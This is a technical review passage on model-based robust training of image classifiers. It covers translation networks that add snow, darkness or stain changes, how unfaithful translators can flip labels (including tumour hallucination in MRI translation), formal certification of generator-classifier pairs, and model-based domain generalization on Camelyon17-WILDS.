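A translation model saves little effort unless it also works on datasets it wasn't trained on. For example, Robey and colleagues suggest learning the change from day to night on European street signs, then using it to train a classifier for American signs without collecting any American night images. They tested nine such transfers. In the first five, the translation model learned to turn blue backgrounds red on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

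| G learned on | Classifier trained and tested on | Change | ERM | MRT | MDA | MAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Blue to red background | 69.3 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 76.1 |
| MNIST | Q-MNIST (digits) | Blue to red background | 87.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| MNIST | E-MNIST (letters) | Blue to red background | 63.5 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| MNIST | K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | Blue to red background | 47.9 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 86.8 |
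| MNIST | USPS (digits) | Blue to red background | 89.9 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
| SVHN | MNIST-m (digits on photographs) | Loss of colour | 76.1 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GTSRB | CURE-TSR | Bright to dark | 47.6 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet | CURE-TSR | Snow | 52.0 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet | CURE-TSR | Dark to bright | 41.5 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

The largest gain, from 47.9% to 89.3% on K-MNIST, comes from about the easiest change one could choose, which is painting a plain background red. The operation is the same whether the image shows a digit or a Japanese character. Simple code could do it too, but the result confirms that a learned translator can apply a simple change to shapes that were not in its training data.

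MNIST-m shows the smallest gains, between 1.0 and 3.1 points. ERM may have lost little accuracy when the colour was removed, leaving the translation model little to recover, but without an ERM score on the coloured images, this can't be checked.

The transfer from GTSRB to CURE-TSR is closest to the example of European and American signs, and it raised accuracy from 47.6% to 73.0%. The translation model G learned from real differences in brightness, and the classifier was tested on simulated darkness. A car maker that trained a translation model on simulated weather would need the opposite transfer, from simulated to real conditions.

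For snow, one can estimate how much of the accuracy gain is lost when the translator is trained on ImageNet instead of CURE-TSR. ERM and PGD training scored 52.0% and 53.0% on snowy signs in both experiments, so the test was almost certainly the same. MDA's gain fell from 22.5 points with the CURE-TSR translator to 10.2 with the ImageNet one, and MRT's fell from 22.0 to 7.4.

The loss could arise because the two datasets used different software to make snow and their pictures differ greatly in size. A flake 14 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph would be two pixels wide if the photograph were shrunk to the size of a CURE-TSR sign. A ten-point gain is still useful for a team with no snowy signs, and it suggests that G learned more than the quirks of one snow program. A team that can collect unlabelled snowy signs would probably do considerably better.

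### Two conditions at once

It is often foggy and dim at the same time, but collecting images of every combination of conditions would take a lot of work. Ten conditions form 45 pairs. Robey and colleagues propose training one translator per condition and applying one after the other:

$$G(x,\delta)=G_1\big(G_2(x,\delta),\,\delta\big)$$

For brightness and snow, G₂ adds snow to the image and G₁ then brightens the result. Neither translator was trained on images with both conditions.

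Both translators receive the same δ, which keeps the nuisance space small but prevents the conditions from varying independently. Suppose δ were a single number between −1 and 1, and higher values meant more light in G₁ and more snow in G₂. The combined translator could then produce bright pictures with heavy snow and dim pictures with light snow, but not dim pictures with heavy snow.

The tie is looser when δ has more numbers. Suppose that brightness depends on u₁·δ and snow on u₂·δ, where u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors. If δ comes uniformly from the box, the correlation between brightness and snow is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

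$$\mathrm{corr}(u_1\cdot\delta,\ u_2\cdot\delta)=u_1\cdot u_2$$

The two translators train separately, so nothing controls this angle. For random directions, the correlation averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√q. That is 0.71 for house numbers, where each setting has two values, and 0.35 for ImageNet, where each has eight. A strong accidental link between the conditions is therefore much more likely for house numbers.

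Using a separate setting for each model, as in G₁(G₂(x, δ₂), δ₁), would remove the link between the two variations. This takes almost no extra work when the settings are drawn at random. A gradient search would have twice as many numbers to adjust, but it could reach the hardest brightness and the hardest snow together, which a shared δ may not allow.

The order of the translators also affects the resulting picture. Suppose that one translator lowers the contrast by shrinking each pixel value's distance from 128 to 40% of what it was, and another adds fog by mixing the picture half and half with a pale grey of 220. If fog comes first, black (0) and white (255) become about 121 and 172. If the contrast change comes first, they become about 148 and 199. Both orders shrink the gap between black and white from 255 levels to 51, but changing the contrast first makes the picture about 28 levels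 brighter throughout than adding fog first.

Order also matters because the translators are learned. G₁ processes the output of G₂, although it was trained on images without the second condition. A brightness translator trained without snowy images might blur the flakes or treat them as patches of light. G₁ also receives any flaws that G₂ leaves in the image.

Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled images from the starting domains of both translators and tested them on images with both changes. For SVHN, they selected real photographs that were both bright and high-contrast. For ImageNet, they applied pairs of ImageNet-C's programs to the test images, using severity 2 for brightness with contrast and severity 1, the mildest, for the other pairs.

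| Test images | ERM | MDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, high brightness and high contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet, high brightness and low contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 |
| ImageNet, high brightness and snow | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet, high brightness and fog | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet, low contrast and fog | 8.4 | 23.2 |

MDA improved on ERM for every pair, and it improved most where ERM's accuracy was very low. Low contrast combined with fog is hard even at the mildest severity, probably because both shrink the differences between pixels and their effects multiply, as in the calculation above. MDA still misclassified more than three quarters of the images with this combination.

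The table doesn't include a classifier trained with only one of the two translators, so the results show that composed translators help, but not how much the composition adds. For bright pictures with low contrast, the contrast translator alone might have produced most of the 36-point gain.

### Kinds of change that G never learned

Model-based training has no mathematical guarantee of a gain on conditions the translation model hasn't learned, since an image with rain streaks, for example, generally lies outside a snow translator's set B(x). Snow training could still help in rain if it taught the classifier to rely on a sign's outline. It could also hurt, for instance if the classifier learned to ignore small bright marks that matter on some signs.

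Earlier work on hand-written distortions gives reason for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which networks memorized the distortion they trained on and failed on others. In one case, training on blurred images did not always help with other kinds of blur, or even with the same blur at other settings. AugMix addresses this by mixing many random operations, which gives much more variety than a translator that has learned only one condition. It improved accuracy on 15 corruptions never used in training, which is stronger evidence of transfer to unlearned conditions than any of the four translator experiments.

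Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained classifiers for snow and for rain, but reported results only on the matching condition. Running the snow classifiers on the rainy signs would directly test whether the gains extend to a condition the translation model has not seen, and would require no new training.

Some evidence comes from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains photographs of real roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) adds one kind of weather at a time to the clear training images and tests each resulting model on all the conditions. The table shows three of these training sets. Higher scores are better, and the last row uses rain that a translation network generated.

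| Added to clear training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real rain | 51.06 | 35.86 | 21.53 | 40.96 |
| Real snow | 51.35 | 34.18 | 21.78 | 44.48 |
| Generated rain | 47.15 | 31.85 | 21.79 | 38.15 |

Training on images of the same weather as the test images helped for snow and rain. Real snow images raised the score on snow by 3.5 points compared with real rain images, and real rain images did better on rain by 1.7 points. But scores on fog improved more after training on rain and snow than after training on fog, so what a model learns from one kind of weather can carry over to another.

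It is less clear that weather caused the gain in fog. Each set of real images also adds new streets and vehicles, which could improve a model in any conditions. Generated rain avoids part of this problem if the generator only changes the weather in existing clear scenes. The model trained on generated rain scored about 3 to 4 points below the one trained on real rain in fog, rain and snow, and matched it at night.

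### From simulated snow to real snow

All the weather in the four 2020 experiments is simulated, so moving to a real road could itself be a new kind of change. Robey and colleagues call artificial variation an effective proxy when natural data is not available, and they support this by pointing to how realistic the images look.

Two more recent works measured the relationship for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a scene. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares many models' scores on ACDC with their scores on simulated corruptions. Averaged over all corruptions, the correlation was 0.759. It was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 for night scenes, which were compared with simulated brightness changes. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on simulated scores explains about 75% of the variation in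 real scores for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) concludes from a similar comparison at severity 3 that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions. The correlation for snow gives this some support, but the correlation for fog gives very little.

Even a high correlation between scores in simulated and real snow doesn't resolve the main uncertainty about translators. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulated scores would be badly misleading about safety. A correlation found across a group of models also may not hold for a classifier trained on imitations of the simulated snow. That classifier could improve on simulated snow by learning patterns specific to one effects program, without improving on real snowy roads.

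An easier check is to compare the simulated pictures with photographs of real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, uses two measurements of appearance for rain and two for snow. At every severity, the simulated weather has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs on these measurements. An engineer could apply the same test to a translator's output using unlabelled winter images. As *CrowdCC* acknowledges, passing the test does not establish that results will carry over to natural weather. Establishing that for snow requires labelled photographs of real snow, though a few hundred for testing would take far less work to label than a full training set.

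## What happens when the translation model is unfaithful

A translation model that produces a convincing snowy picture of the wrong sign is more dangerous than one whose pictures look nothing like snow, because the error is less obvious. If G turns a clear 60 km/h sign into a snowy 80 km/h sign, the classifier trains on the new picture with the label "60 km/h", and nobody notices unless they compare the picture with the original.

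### Eight snapshots of one translator

Robey and colleagues tested how the quality of G affects the classifier. They trained MUNIT on the SVHN shift from low to high contrast and saved copies of G after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps. With each copy, they ran five trials of MRT with ten draws and tested the resulting classifiers on high-contrast images.

The classifier's accuracy rose as the translation model G trained longer. After 10 steps, G produced random noise, and the classifier did about as well as ERM, which scored 55.9% on this shift. After 4,000 steps, G changed the contrast and kept the digits intact. If G was then as good as the model used in the main comparison, where MRT scored 74.3%, the longer training raised accuracy by about 18 points.

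The result for noise suggests that a useless translator does little harm. Half the loss terms still came from clear photographs, and the classifier learned about as well as it would have from those photographs alone. Mild flaws also seem tolerable. When Robey used a translator trained on handwritten digits to recolour pictures of clothing, the pictures lost some detail and gained artefacts, but MRT still beat ERM by 12 points. Misleading pictures are therefore a better candidate explanation than noise or slight blurring for why MAT scored 14 points below ERM on dark house numbers.

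The snapshot experiment compares partly trained versions of G with a fully trained one, so it doesn't help an engineer choose between two fully trained translators. As G trains, its images probably become at the same time more realistic, more varied and truer to the original digit, and any of these changes could raise the classifier's accuracy. The experiment tracks only the number of training steps and doesn't measure fidelity separately. Contrast is also an easy change for MUNIT to make, because its style code scales whole feature maps. A more informative test would take several fully trained translators, measure how often each preserves the label, and compare the resulting classifiers.

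### A perfect match can swap the labels

Suppose that A and B each contain equal numbers of 60 and 80 signs. A network could add snow to every picture and also repaint each 60 as an 80 and vice versa. Its outputs could have exactly the distribution P_B, so even a perfect discriminator could not tell them from real snowy signs, but every label would be wrong.

MUNIT's reconstruction losses don't rule this out. Start with a faithful MUNIT, and let σ be an operation on content codes that exchanges the two kinds of sign and leaves the overall distribution of codes unchanged. Then replace the content encoder and the decoder of the snowy domain with

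$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Enc}}{}_B^c(x)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{Enc}_B^c(x)\big),\qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{Dec}}_B(c,s)=\mathrm{Dec}_B\big(\sigma^{-1}(c),\,s\big)$$

The new encoder and decoder reconstruct a snowy picture as before, because σ and its inverse cancel. A clear 60 sign now becomes a snowy 80 sign, but the new encoder gives that picture the content code of the 60 sign, so the content loss doesn't change. The style and adversarial losses don't change either, so MUNIT's objective has the same value for the faithful network and the swapped one.

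In practice, the network's structure favours faithful translations. The content branch preserves the layout of the picture, so copying a digit is easier than drawing a different one. This probably protects better against turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign, which has a different outline, than against turning one speed limit sign into another that differs in one digit.

If the classes are not equally common in A and B, an exact match has to change some labels. Let a_c and b_c be the shares of class c in A and B. Provided that every picture in B clearly shows its class, an exact match changes the class of at least this share of the images:

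$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|a_c-b_c|$$

If stop signs make up 50% of A and 80% of B, the sum is 30%. That 30% of images must all start as other signs, which make up half of A, so 60% of the other signs must become stop signs.

Real winter footage could easily have such an imbalance. A team that films snow on mountain roads and clear weather in a city will collect more bend-warning signs in its snowy images. CURE-TSR largely avoids this problem because its makers added simulated weather to existing signs, so the proportions of sign types should be similar at every severity. Its good results are therefore weak evidence that the method works when the footage for each weather condition comes from a different place.

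### Tumours that appear and disappear

Medical image translation provides direct evidence of such changes. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of MRI brain scan (Flair) into another (T1). They used synthetic scans from a public collection, which included the true T1 image for every Flair image.

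Half of the 1,700 image slices showed a tumour. CycleGAN trains on unpaired images, so this proportion could be kept in the Flair images while it was varied in the T1 images from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. The trained models then translated 300 held-out slices, and a separate classifier checked each output for a tumour.

The share of outputs with a tumour rose with the share of target T1 images in the training set that had one. CycleGAN removed tumours from scans of sick patients when no target image had a tumour, and added tumours to healthy brains when every target image did. Its cycle consistency loss did not prevent this. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network can hide information in the translated image that lets the second network restore a missing tumour when it translates the image back.

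The separate classifier was only 80% accurate, so its label for a single image is unreliable. But its ordinary mistakes should not depend on which T1 images CycleGAN trained on, so the trend is still good evidence. Example images also show changes that the classifier missed. In some scans it labelled a tumour as present at every proportion, although the tumour almost vanished at one end of the range and grew at the other. Counting changed labels can therefore understate how much the translation altered the tumours.

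The same experiment included two kinds of network that train on paired images:

| Network | Training data | What happened as the share of tumours changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CycleGAN | Unpaired | The largest changes of class |
| Conditional GAN | Paired | Steadier classes, but pixel errors varied |
| Pixel differences only (L1) | Paired | The least bias, except with no tumours in training |

The conditional GAN's discriminator receives the original scan along with the output, while the L1 network has no discriminator and minimizes only the average pixel difference from the true T1 image. L1 training failed when the training pairs contained no tumours, because the network had never learned to render one. Training only on scans with tumours did not cause the opposite problem, probably because those scans also contain plenty of healthy tissue.

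The contrast between CycleGAN and the paired networks comes partly from the experimental design. For the paired networks, the share of tumours changed in both domains together, so only CycleGAN was trained on mismatched domains. The comparison shows that unpaired training is vulnerable to this mismatch, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial loss.

*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests that if tumours are more common in one domain, the discriminator may learn to use them to identify an image's domain, and the translator can then fool it by adding or removing tumours. The same could happen with traffic signs if a discriminator learned that bend warnings usually appear in snowy images.

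Cohen and colleagues advise against showing translated scans to doctors, but say they don't mean to discourage using these losses for data augmentation. That is reasonable if some wrong labels are acceptable. Model-based training copies the original label to the translated image without checking that it still applies, so if translation removes a tumour from a scan, the classifier still trains on that scan as an example of a tumour.

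### Red digits that kept their shape

Distribution matching can leave labels intact even when an exact match would require changing them. In one of Robey's experiments with handwritten digits, every 0 in both A and B had a red background and every other digit had a blue one. All the test images had red backgrounds. ERM scored 9.8%, which is the share of zeros in the standard test set, so it had probably learned to classify every red image as a 0. MRT with ten draws scored 97.4%.

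Domain B contained no red 7s, so a translator that matched B's distribution exactly would have had to change a blue 7 into a 0 when turning it red. MRT's accuracy shows that the translator must usually have changed only the background. In a second experiment, with digits 0 to 4 on blue and 5 to 9 on red, MRT scored 96.4% on red digits and ERM 50.7%.

These labels stayed correct because the match was imperfect. The style code can recolour a whole background far more easily than the decoder can redraw a digit, and the discriminator evidently did not force the decoder to redraw digits. A stronger discriminator or longer training could in principle have made the labels less accurate, the opposite of the trend in the snapshot test. Small tumours are more at risk, since erasing one changes only a small part of the scan.

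### Searching for high loss also finds faults

An image with the wrong label usually has a high loss once the classifier has learned to classify signs. MRT and MAT search for images with high loss, so they tend to select the translation model's mistakes.

Suppose that a share p of the settings in Δ produce a picture that no longer matches its label, and that these pictures have the highest losses. If MRT chooses the worst of k draws separately for each image, the chance that it selects a faulty picture is

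$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 2%, this is 18% for ten draws and 64% for fifty. The calculation changes if MRT compares the total losses of whole batches, as its printed algorithm does. The selected round then cannot have more faults than the worst of the k rounds, which gives a much lower ceiling for a batch of 64:

| Draws | Faulty pictures, chosen per image | Faulty pictures, chosen per batch (at most) |
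| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 7% |

MRT chooses whole batches of images, which makes it poor at finding hard ones but also protects it from a flawed translator. An engineer who switches to choosing images individually should check the translator first.

These shares understate the effect on training, because faulty pictures also produce larger gradients. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p_y, the total probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels. Suppose this is 0.1 for a typical good picture and close to 1 for a faulty one. Faulty pictures would then supply about 17% of the total gradient on the translated images at a 2% fault rate, and about 69% at an 18% fault rate. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because its loss shrinks on good pictures and grows on faulty ones.

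An exact search would be even worse. Suppose G turns a clear 60 sign into a snowy 60 for 98% of settings and a snowy 80 for the other 2%, and makes the reverse mistake equally often with 80 signs. Let u be the snowy 60 and v the snowy 80, and let a and b be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the label "60" on u and v, respectively.

Training on the average loss leads to a = 0.98 and b = 0.02, so the classifier still reads both signs correctly. Training on the exact maximum minimizes

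$$-\log\min(a,b)\;-\;\log\big(1-\max(a,b)\big)$$

The first term is the worst loss for a clear 60 sign, and the second is the worst loss for a clear 80 sign. The sum is lowest at a = b = ½, where the classifier is just guessing. The fault rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a fault at one setting in a million would have the same effect. The same problem arises when a pixel bound is so large that two different signs share an allowed image.

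Real searches are too limited to reach this extreme, but the example shows why a flawed translation model does less harm with random draws. Rare faults act like a small amount of label noise in MDA, whereas a better search in MRT or MAT makes the same faults more common in training.

### Faulty pictures as an explanation for MAT's decline

MAT's accuracy on SVHN brightness was about six points lower with five or ten gradient steps than with one. Robey and colleagues attribute the drop to harder images, and Robey's thesis attributes MAT's weak results to local search. Another possible explanation is that the translation model produced faulty images. If some settings make a house number so bright that the digit disappears, each extra step could move more images towards those settings.

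This would fit MRT's results on the same shift, where accuracy rose slightly with more draws. If MRT chose whole batches, it would have selected few faulty images, whereas MAT follows a separate gradient for every image. The same explanation would also fit MAT's very low score on dark house numbers.

But MAT recovered to 79.9% at twenty steps before falling again at fifty, which would not happen if faults built up steadily. The formula for random draws also does not apply to MAT, because its steps are not independent and it reaches a faulty setting only if the loss rises along the way. The hypothesis is untested. The most direct test would be to save the pictures that MAT selects with one step and with fifty, and ask people to read the digits without seeing the labels. If people read both sets equally well, faulty pictures are not the cause.

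### Ways to keep the label

The snapshot test supports training the translator for long enough, though the red digits show that a closer match to B is not always safer. The experiment on brain scans supports using paired images where possible, but paired photographs of the same sign in clear and snowy weather are scarce. A network that minimizes only pixel differences also produces a single output per input, so there is no setting δ to vary. Wong and Kolter's generator avoids this by combining paired images with a code for the change.

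Keeping each class equally common in A and B should also help, judging by how closely CycleGAN's errors followed the imbalance. The images from B have no labels, so an engineer cannot simply count the signs in each class, but filming the same roads in summer and winter would bring the proportions closer.

*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* proposes an additional loss for the parts of an image that must survive translation, marked by masks or annotations. For a speed limit sign, the mask would cover the digits. The proposal is untested. If the loss penalizes every change inside the mask, G will learn to keep snow off the digits, and the classifier will never train on signs whose digits are partly covered.

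Checking the outputs by hand takes little effort by comparison. If reviewers read 300 randomly translated signs and find no changed labels, the fault rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time. That may be good enough for MDA, but for MRT with a separate choice for each image, a 1% rate could still make almost 10% of the pictures faulty with ten draws and 39% with fifty.

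Checking the pictures that the search selects is better than checking a random sample. With a fault rate of 2% and ten draws per image, 100 selected pictures would contain about 18 faults, compared with two in 100 random ones. Reviewers would also see exactly what the classifier trains on. They should do this late in training, when faulty pictures are easiest to tell apart by their loss.

### What a formal certificate adds

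Testing a classifier on translated images covers only a finite number of settings, but a formal verifier tries to prove that the classifier is right for every setting in a chosen range. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori, Robey, Pappas, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) joins a generator and a classifier into one network and verifies the combined network.

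Their generator was a conditional variational autoencoder of the kind that Wong and Kolter used, with a code z for the change. For a given image x with label y, the property to prove is

$$\|z\|\le r\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{the classifier labels } G\big(x,\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big)\ \text{as } y$$

Here r is the size of the range, and the networks μ(x) and σ(x) set the centre and scale of the codes for each image. A successful proof covers infinitely many generated images.

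Many verifiers can only handle networks made of straight-line pieces, but an image generator's last layer usually applies a curved function, such as the sigmoid, to every value in the picture. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between straight lines, which allows some outputs that the real network can't produce. Any property the verifier proves for this looser version also holds for the real network.

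If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program checks whether the real network behaves the same way. If the network doesn't, the program tightens the lines around that point just enough to exclude the false counterexample, then tries again. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, this raised the average range the verifier could prove from 0.273 to 0.287 for one pair of networks. The gain was modest, but it appeared in all ten combinations of generator and classifier.

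They also checked how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify for classifiers trained with ERM:

| Dataset and change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The classifier may still get an uncertified image right, since the verifier had a limit of 20 minutes. Rows are also hard to compare, because each generator has its own scale for z. A range of 0.1 might cover a slight change for one generator and a large one for another.

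For slanted digits, Wu and colleagues compared MDA with training methods that did not use the generator. One of these was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label equally well under several training conditions. Accuracy is measured on the whole test set, and the certified share on the first 500 images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on generated digits | Certified at r = 0.05 | Certified at r = 0.1 |
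| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA had the best results on generated digits and the highest certified shares, but it scored 0.7 points lower than ERM on ordinary digits. IRM and PGD training had almost the same accuracy on generated digits, but at the larger range the verifier certified twice as many images for PGD training as for IRM. Classifiers with similar average accuracy can therefore behave very differently over the whole range of settings, although some of the gap in certified images could come from the time limit.

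MDA's advantage comes partly from the test, which uses pictures from the same kind of generator that MDA trains with. A certificate applies only to pictures that G can produce within the chosen range. If G returned the original photograph for every z, every correctly classified image would receive a certificate, but none of these certificates would be evidence that the classifier works on pictures with snow.

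Wong and Kolter's theory gives conditions under which a real changed image is likely to lie close to some generated one. A proof about the generated image does not extend to the real one, because the classifier could still classify the two differently. Extending it would require certifying a small region around every generated image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's conditions may fail in practice and recommend inspecting the generated changes.

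Failed proofs can help people inspect the generator's output. When the verifier finds a real counterexample, it produces a picture the classifier got wrong, and a person can see whether the digit is still readable. If it isn't, the generator needs more training or better data. A worst-case search during training would have trained the classifier on the same picture.

These experiments use networks much smaller than ResNet and small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. No classifier joined to MUNIT was certified in this work. MUNIT's adaptive normalization divides by a standard deviation that changes with the image, which would add many more curved functions for the verifier to bound.

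Verification software is improving partly through an annual competition, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. At least three of the eight competing tools attempted the competition's dist-shift benchmark, including Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues used. Because a false proof is worse than no proof, an incorrect answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

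A rival team found that the competition version of Marabou could give unsound results on a vision transformer benchmark, because the optimization program it relied on sometimes reported no counterexample when one should have existed. The fault involved layer types that the 2022 generators and classifiers did not use.

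## Staining differences between hospitals and the invariance constraint

The tests of model-based training on snow, haze and rain all used simulated weather. Tissue slides allow a test on real variation, because laboratories that prepare the same kind of tissue produce slides with different colours. Most laboratories dye a thin slice with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei bluish purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. The shades depend on the scanner, the age and composition of the dyes, and how the laboratory fixed the tissue.

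### Five hospitals and a shortcut through colour

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark of datasets with real shifts of this kind. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, has 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels from 50 lymph-node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies 34,904 patches for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test.

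Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) does badly at the new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the image classifier DenseNet-121, trained this way, reached 96.6% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new ones.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) suggests that a network can do well on the training hospitals by learning a colour threshold, because tumour and healthy patches there differ in average colour. Stronger or weaker dyes at another laboratory shift these colours, so the threshold no longer separates the patches correctly.

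This task is harder than the earlier ones in that training may not use any images from the test hospital, even unlabelled ones. Researchers call this problem domain generalization. A snow translator, by contrast, learned from unlabelled snowy images.

### The same output under every stain

Robey, Pappas and Hassani adapted their method to this problem in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021). The new method, MBDG, requires the classifier to give nearly the same output for a patch and for restained versions of it.

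The translation model G is again a MUNIT network, trained only on data from the training hospitals. Robey and colleagues used the pooled training patches for both of its image collections, so G learns to give any patch a stain that occurs somewhere in the pool. Tumours are therefore equally common in both collections, which removes the imbalance that made CycleGAN add and erase tumours in brain scans. However, colour is still correlated with tumour in the pool, so a discriminator could learn that healthy tissue rarely has the typical colour of a tumour patch, and push G to alter the tissue.

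The theory rests on two assumptions about how hospitals differ. Let X be an idealized image of the tissue, unaffected by any hospital's stain, and let Y be its label. At a hospital with setting δ, the image is X^δ and the label is Y^δ.

1. The images at that hospital have the same distribution as G(X, δ).
2. The stain doesn't change what an image implies about its label:

$$P(Y=y\mid X=x)=P\big(Y^{\delta}=y\mid X^{\delta}=G(x,\delta)\big)$$

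Together these mean that all hospitals see the same mix of tissue and differ only in how it looks, which is not quite true of Camelyon17-WILDS. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* points out that the hospitals see different proportions of cancer stages, which affects cell shapes. A translator that varies only the stain can't supply cell shapes that are missing from the training slides.

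The goal is a classifier f that does well at the worst hospital:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(G(X,\delta)),Y)\big]$$

Here Δ contains the settings of all possible hospitals. Unlike in the earlier min-max objective, the maximum is outside the average, so the adversary has to pick one stain for all patches rather than the worst one for each patch.

Robey and colleagues then consider only classifiers whose output does not change under G. For such a classifier, f(G(X, δ)) can be replaced by f(X), and there is no δ left to maximize over:

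$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,\delta))\ \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and all } \delta\in\Delta$$

If the second assumption holds exactly, the true probability of a tumour is the same for x and all its restained versions, so the constraint still allows a classifier that outputs the true probabilities.

Exact equality is too strict for a neural network. The relaxed version allows a small average difference γ for each setting:

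$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(X),\,f(G(X,\delta))\big)\big]\le\gamma,\qquad d(p,q)=\sum_{c}p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The difference d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. In experiments on coloured digits, Robey and colleagues set the limit γ to 0.025. A patch whose tumour probability falls from 90% to 82% after restaining has a d of almost exactly 0.025. But the limit applies to the average, so it would also allow about one patch in 180 to fall from 99% to 1% if the others did not change.

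### Updating the multiplier

To train under the constraint, MBDG gives it a price λ, called a multiplier or dual variable, and solves

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{w}\ L(w)+\lambda\,\big(D(w)-\gamma\big)$$

L is the average classification loss, and D is the average difference between the outputs for original and restained patches. Each batch of m labelled patches goes through the following steps:

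1. Split every patch xⱼ into its content code and style code, and discard the style code.
2. Draw a new style code δⱼ from a standard Gaussian and produce the restained patch G(xⱼ, δⱼ).
3. Compute L on the original patches only.
4. Compute the average difference:

$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}d\big(f(x_j),\,f(G(x_j,\delta_j))\big)$$

5. Move the weights w one step to lower L + λD. This is the primal step.
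6. Update the multiplier, which is the dual step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(D-\gamma)\big)$$

While the difference D between the classifier's outputs on the two patches exceeds γ, λ grows, which pushes the classifier harder to treat the patches alike. Once D is below γ, λ shrinks. With the default step size η = 0.05 and γ = 0.025, a difference of 0.5 raises λ by 0.024 per batch. Because D can't be negative, λ falls by at most 0.00125 per batch, so it can rise much faster than it falls.

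Robey and colleagues prove that the best value of this training problem is close to that of the original one if γ is small, the network is flexible enough and there are many training images. The proof assumes the true G, and it compares the best achievable losses without bounding the trained classifier's error at a new hospital. If all three training hospitals used the same stain, every classifier would satisfy the constraint on those hospitals, including one that relies on a colour threshold.

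### Random stains instead of the worst ones

MBDG samples δ instead of searching for hard settings, so each patch gets one random stain, as in MDA with a single draw. It samples from MUNIT's Gaussian, which avoids the mismatch that arose when training drew codes from a box.

The theory contains a mild form of worst-case search, because it has a separate multiplier for each training hospital and the multipliers grow fastest where the outputs differ most. In practice, Robey and colleagues use a single multiplier for all hospitals, so a large difference for one kind of stain can go unnoticed when the differences for the others are small.

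MDA, MRT and MAT all train the classifier to give the restained patch its correct label. MBDG only requires the output on the restained patch to match the output on the original, even if that output is wrong. The difference D therefore needs no labels, so a team could in principle also compute it on unlabelled slides. But MBDG still depends on a faithful translator. If G erases a tumour, the constraint pushes the classifier towards similar outputs for tumour and healthy tissue.

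### Large gains on tissue, small gains on satellite images

The table shows accuracy in per cent on two WILDS datasets. CORAL aligns the statistics of the network's features across training domains, and ARM trains a network to adapt to a batch of unlabelled test images.

| Method | Camelyon17-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 73.3 ± 9.9 | 51.3 ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 60.9 ± 15.3 | 51.1 ± 0.4 |
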